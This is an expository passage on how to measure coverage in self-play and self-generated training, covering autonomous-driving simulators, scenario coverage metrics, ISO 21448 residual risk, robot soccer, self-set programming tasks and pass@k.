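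### Traffic that behaves differently

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, measured how much the surrounding traffic affects a driving policy's performance. They trained their own policy by self-play and tested it with different kinds of traffic in 1,000 highly interactive scenes. The score runs from 0 to 100. A drive scores zero if the policy causes a collision, leaves the road or doesn't reach its goal. Otherwise, the score depends on comfort and lane keeping.

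| Other traffic | Score of the self-play policy |
|---|---|
| Copies of the policy | 59.5 |
| A second self-play policy, set to drive aggressively | 58.4 |
| A model that imitates human drivers | 48.5 |
| A simple rule for following the car ahead | 46.7 |
| The second self-play policy, set to drive cautiously | 44.3 |
| Recorded human drivers | 38.8 |

The recorded drivers can't react to the policy, so that row probably overstates the difficulty of driving among people. The comparison with rule-based traffic is fairer. With the simplest reward, the policy almost never caused a collision when driving among copies of itself, but it caused roughly ten times as many among rule-based cars. The gap did not narrow steadily over 100 billion steps of training.

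Gigaflow's policy did well among rule-based cars. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute this to the random reward weights, which filled its training with different kinds of driver. That is plausible, but Gigaflow also trained for about ten times as many steps, and nobody has varied the reward weights and the training length separately. Varied traffic can also come from sources other than self-play. *DriveZero* (2026) compared self-play with training a single car among recorded and rule-based vehicles, and found no consistent advantage for self-play.

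Copies of an agent can also settle on habits that people don't share. *SPACeR* (2025) calls this divergence from human behaviour one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, found a clear case after training on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to deploy their policy. They set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. A line on the side road marked where the side-road car should give way.

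There were no collisions, but in 59 percent of the encounters the car on the main road gave way, although a human driver there would expect the other car to wait. Hiding the lines from the policy changed the result in only one encounter. The map contained such lines throughout training, but the reward had no term for them, and two copies of the policy can work out who goes first without them.

The same policy sometimes ran red lights by driving past in the oncoming lane. The simulator penalised a car for crossing a red line, but the line spanned only the car's own lane. A log of situations would have recorded each instance as practice at a red light.

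Sisask and colleagues also checked whether random reward weights had produced different drivers. The weight for staying on the road ranged from 0 to 1, but changing it affected the driving only below about 0.25. A developer who counted each setting as a driving style would have overstated the variety. Their policy trained on 57 simulated years of driving and scored 29 out of 100 on a CARLA benchmark, where Gigaflow's scored 93. More training might therefore remove some of its faults, but it would not add a reward for giving way.

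### What the simulator can produce

*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) lists construction zones, clusters of crashed vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians among the things Gigaflow didn't model. According to *SHRED* (2026), all of Gigaflow's agents also shared the same bicycle-like dynamics, so even its pedestrians had to steer like vehicles. The policy could therefore have had a perfect record in self-play without ever meeting a person who steps sideways off the kerb.

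The TerraZero simulator, from the company Applied Intuition, fills these gaps with eight generators for rule-based road users and obstacles. A scene can use any subset of them, which gives 256 combinations before the program randomises the map, the signals, the vehicles and the rewards. The policy trained in TerraZero ranked first on both a standard nuPlan test and InterPlan, a set of rarer and more interactive scenes.

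Wu and colleagues describe the supply of scenes as effectively unbounded, but an unbounded supply can still omit whole categories. If no generator produces a fallen tree, for example, the agent will never encounter one in training, however long it trains.

Most of this work also gives the policy the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, whereas a real car must infer them from its sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) and *Pictura* (2026) train on simulated camera views instead. Pictura keeps this fast by drawing only boxes, lanes and lines. Its policy therefore practises with objects that block its view, but not with glare or a dirty lens.

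### Scenario coverage and its totals

Safety engineers divide driving into *scenarios*, such as a car cutting in from the left. They check these against the *operational design domain*, the conditions a system is designed for, such as motorways in dry weather. *SCOUT* (2025) defines coverage as the degree to which a dataset includes all the conditions, behaviours and hazards possible in that domain. Coverage in this sense is hard to express as a percentage because nobody has a complete list of hazards.

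de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, therefore build their metrics on totals that a developer can count. They rule out kilometres driven as a measure of coverage because there is no limit to how far a car can drive, so no distance corresponds to 100 percent. Their main metric uses a list C of scenario categories and a list L of tags, such as "vehicle on the left":

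coverage(n) = [1 / (n · |L| · |C|)] · Σ min(n, N)

Here N is the number of recorded scenarios with a given category and tag, |L| and |C| are the lengths of the lists, and the sum runs over every combination. Once a combination has n examples, more examples don't increase the sum, so extra recordings of ordinary lane changes can't make up for a missing kind of cut-in.

The researchers applied this measure to recordings from German motorways, using 10 categories and 18 tags. Each of the 180 combinations had at least ten examples, so coverage(10) was 100 percent. The tags described only vehicle types, positions and movements, so the score could be the same even if the recordings included no rain or pedestrians.

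Another of their metrics measures the share of recorded time that falls within at least one scenario on the list. That share was about 75 percent. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise it to 100 percent without any new recordings.

*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) defines the total set of situations differently, by combining 21 driving behaviours with the conditions in which a car may have to perform them. It proposes scoring the logs of a whole fleet this way, but leaves that to future work.

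| Metric | What counts as 100 percent | What a perfect score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tags by category | Every chosen tag occurs n times in every chosen category | Anything without a tag or category |
| Time | Every recorded moment belongs to a scenario | Anything that never happened during recording |
| Actors | Every relevant road user appears in a scenario | Moments when that road user was nearby but not in a scenario |
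| Actors over time | Every relevant road user is in a scenario whenever it is relevant | Road users outside the chosen distance, and unrecorded events |
| Behaviours by conditions | Every listed behaviour occurs in every listed condition | Behaviours and conditions not on the lists |

Even with an agreed total, coverage may not predict mistakes. In *What Did I Learn?*, Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025) tested this on a planner trained on recorded driving in Singapore and evaluated in Boston. They described each scene by a combination of nine patterns, such as entering a roundabout or following another vehicle. A scene's coverage was the number of matching scenes in the training data divided by a target number, capped at 1. They multiplied this by one minus the scene's complexity to get a competence score.

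The score's correlation with the planner's errors was only about −0.1, accounting for about 1 percent of the variation. Neumann and Gros found a much clearer link between rarity and error in Connect Four, where they could count exact positions. Nine patterns are very coarse by comparison. Braat and colleagues suggest that their descriptions left out details that affect performance, and note that a planner can get an unfamiliar scene right, for example by staying still behind a stopped car.

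### Unknown hazardous scenarios

The car industry has a standard for accidents that happen when nothing is broken, such as when a sensor works as designed but the software misreads the scene. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), sorts scenarios into four areas. According to *What is SOTIF*, a guide from the software vendor Ansys, each scenario is either known or unknown and either safe or unsafe. Low sun that blinds a camera is a known hazard. An unknown hazard might be a combination of shadow, road paint and a passing trailer that no engineer has thought of.

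Developers try to discover the unknown hazards, and ISO also requires them to evaluate the risk from those that remain. No list of scenarios can do this, so they turn to statistics. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, set out the standard's example of an emergency braking system that might brake for no reason:

1. Divide the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. This gives the average distance between such collisions among human drivers.
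2. Require the system to brake wrongly no more often than that, with a safety factor if desired.
3. Assume that the errors are independent and occur at a constant rate, and calculate how far test cars must drive to demonstrate it.

By the rule of three, testers need to drive about 2.5 million kilometres without a crash to show with 95 percent confidence that a car crashes no more often than once in 829,000 kilometres. If the policy changes, they may have to drive that distance again. For more automated systems, the same calculation gives distances that Betschinske and colleagues call unfeasible. They reviewed proposals for reducing the distance, including simulation, and found that none could fully replace road testing.

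Regulators have not prescribed a coverage figure either. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved what *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that the rules centre on a *safety case*, a structured argument that the manufacturer must support with evidence. An official's summary of the draft, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, also stresses monitoring vehicles in service, which can reveal hazards that nobody listed beforehand.

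Bounds on the failure rate apply to driving as well as games, since they need a random sample of driving and a reliable way to detect failures, but no list of situations. Attacker training applies only in part, because the developer has to limit the attacker to behaviour that real drivers might show, and the result depends on that limit. The strong guarantees for zero-sum games don't apply, because an equilibrium among copies of an agent doesn't guarantee how the agent will perform with drivers who follow another convention.

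### A robot that learned soccer

Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that learned soccer in a simulator by playing against recent versions of itself. Its only objective was to score. At first it could hardly walk, but it later learned to get up after a fall, dribble past a defender, shield the ball and tackle. After 140 simulated years, the company transferred the policy to a real robot and had it play a match.

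The transfer is impressive because a humanoid's balance depends on contacts that simulators reproduce only approximately. But the announcement's only evidence of coverage is the simulated time and videos. It includes no win rate, number of falls, or count of the body or ball positions that training reached. Skild AI sells robot software and presents the result as a breakthrough, so it had little reason to publish failures.

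Simulated years have the same weakness as kilometres. A robot could spend most of 140 simulated years jogging in the middle of the pitch and very little time lying on its side against a wall. A developer could learn more by grouping situations coarsely, for example by the robot's posture, its distance to the ball and the surface under each foot, and counting visits to each group. As in the video-game map that Gordillo and colleagues explored, the counts would depend heavily on how coarse the groups are.

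Some criteria suit robot soccer better than driving, because soccer teams try to beat each other. The company could freeze the policy and train an attacker against it in the simulator. This would be especially worthwhile because the policy trained against recent versions of itself, and a policy trained that way can lose the ability to beat older strategies. The attacker might win by exploiting a flaw in the simulated physics, so testers would have to try its winning tactics on the real robot.

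A proof for the whole robot is not yet feasible. Verification is already difficult for drones whose state has six dimensions, and a humanoid has dozens of joints, each with an angle and a speed. Developers can instead randomise the physics during training. Sisask and colleagues varied tyre grip and steering strength without giving the policy the values. Without the hidden variation in steering and acceleration, their models made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where cars respond differently to the controls. Such variation widens the region that training covers, but only along the dimensions that developers thought to vary.

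### Models that set their own tasks

A language model can practise without an opponent if it sets tasks for itself. *Absolute Zero* (2025) does this with programming:

1. The model looks at some earlier tasks and writes a new one, consisting of a short program and an input.
2. A computer runs the program to check that it works, is safe and always gives the same output. This also produces the correct answer.
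3. The model then tries to solve tasks of three types. It predicts the output, finds an input that would give a certain output, or writes a program that fits a set of examples.
4. Training reinforces correct answers, and the valid tasks go into a store that provides examples for later ones.

Suppose the program doubles a number and adds one. In the first type of task, the model gets the program and the input 3, and has to give the output, 7. In the second, it gets the program and the output 7, and has to find the input, 3. In the third, it gets input-output pairs, such as 3 and 7 or 5 and 11, and has to write the program.

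Running the code shows whether each answer is correct, so a developer can measure the exact error rate on any sample of these tasks, as with chess endgame tables. This works only for tasks that a program can check, which excludes tactful advice and sound legal judgment, however many tasks the model sets.

Exploitability doesn't carry over to self-play between a task-setter and a solver, because a task-setter rewarded only when the solver fails could always ask for the factors of an enormous number. Developers therefore usually reward the task-setter for problems that the solver gets right some of the time. The task-setter then gets no reward for testing a weakness that makes the solver fail every time.

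Such a reward also depends only on difficulty, so a task-setter could earn it indefinitely with one family of moderately hard string puzzles. A developer can detect this by counting distinct programs, comparing their structure or sorting them by topic. The choice of unit matters as much here as it did for board positions, because renaming a variable changes a program's text but not the task.

Model training can narrow in this way. Avestimehr and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which models trained repeatedly on generated data lost part of their original range, and others in which keeping real data in the mix reduced the damage. In their theory, a system that finds, checks and learns from new items will eventually find every valid item in a finite domain if four conditions hold:

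- It never forgets a valid item it has found.
- Every undiscovered item keeps getting a real chance of appearing.
- The checker accepts each valid item with at least some fixed probability.
- The checker never accepts an invalid item.

The last condition gets harder to meet as training succeeds. Suppose half of what a model generates is invalid and the checker wrongly accepts 1 percent of that half. When 10 percent of the output is valid and new, invalid items are about 5 percent of what is added to the store. When only 0.1 percent of the output is valid and new, they are about 83 percent. A program that checks formal proofs or runs code can keep this error rate very low, but a language model that grades essays probably can't.

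### Letting the model choose where to explore

A model can also explore a computer system instead of writing tasks. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* reports on a method from Induction Labs in which a model reached up to five times more diverse states than a fixed policy. The company then used only this experience to train a model that predicts how a computer terminal responds to commands. The new model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of that skill.

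The figures come from Induction Labs and appear in a profile of its co-founder, so the company has an interest in reporting a large number. The article also doesn't define what counts as a distinct state. If changing one character in a file creates a new state, a fivefold increase is easy to achieve. A fixed policy is also a modest baseline, since it explores the same way whatever it finds.

The test result is better evidence that the exploration was useful, because it measures what a model learned from the data. AlphaZero's match results are better evidence than its opening frequencies for the same reason. Neither figure gives the share of relevant terminal situations that the model reached, because nobody knows the total.

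### Coverage as success within k attempts

Researchers who work on language models often use "coverage" for something else: the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, also written pass@k. If the model solves problem i with probability pᵢ on each attempt, and there are m problems, the expected coverage is

pass@k = (1/m) Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

The term (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ is the probability that k attempts all fail. The same expression gives the probability that a position never appears in k games, but here every problem has equal weight.

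To estimate pass@k, a developer can make n attempts at a problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k attempts would include at least one of them:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct answers in 10 attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78 percent.

This number can fall while the model appears to improve. For example, before training, a model might solve 50 of 100 test problems in 40 percent of attempts, another 30 in 2 percent, and the last 20 never. Training might then double its success on the first group to 80 percent but reduce it on the second to 0.05 percent.

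| Attempts per problem | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 40% |
| 10 | 55% | 50% |
| 200 | 79% | 53% |

A developer who looks only at single attempts sees the score nearly double. The loss also affects later training, which can reinforce a correct answer only if the model produces one. With 16 attempts at a problem in the second group, the original model has a 28 percent chance of producing at least one correct answer, while the trained model has a 0.8 percent chance.

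Pass@k can also overstate a model's ability. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing scores 94 percent when allowed ten attempts per question. The score also covers only a fixed list of problems, so a perfect result doesn't show that the model can handle a kind of problem missing from the list.

### What the starting model allows

The starting model limits what later training can find. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that a system can never discover anything outside its original range if retraining never gives a positive probability to something the model couldn't produce before. Language models give almost every text some probability, so their practical limit is what they can produce with the available computing power, which effectively rules out an answer with a probability of one in a trillion.

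The coverage coefficient reflects the same limit. If the starting model solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts, a policy that always solves it must produce some particular correct answer at least 2,000 times as often as the starting model does. The policy's coefficient relative to the starting model's own data is therefore at least 2,000.

Developers often keep training close to the starting model to prevent collapse. In the simplified model of Avestimehr and colleagues, this guarantees that the probability Q of any answer stays within a fixed factor of its starting probability B:

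B · e^(−c) ≤ Q ≤ B · e^c

If training begins at the starting model, c is ηL/λ, where η is the strength of the reward, L is the largest difference between two scores, and λ is the strength of the pull towards the starting model. With c = 5, training can make an answer at most 148 times more or less likely. No answer the starting model could give disappears, but one that starts with a probability of one in a million stays below 0.015 percent.

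A weaker pull raises that ceiling but makes the model more likely to lose other answers. The alternative is to change which answers the model can reach, for instance by combining earlier solutions or having people supply examples it would almost never produce.
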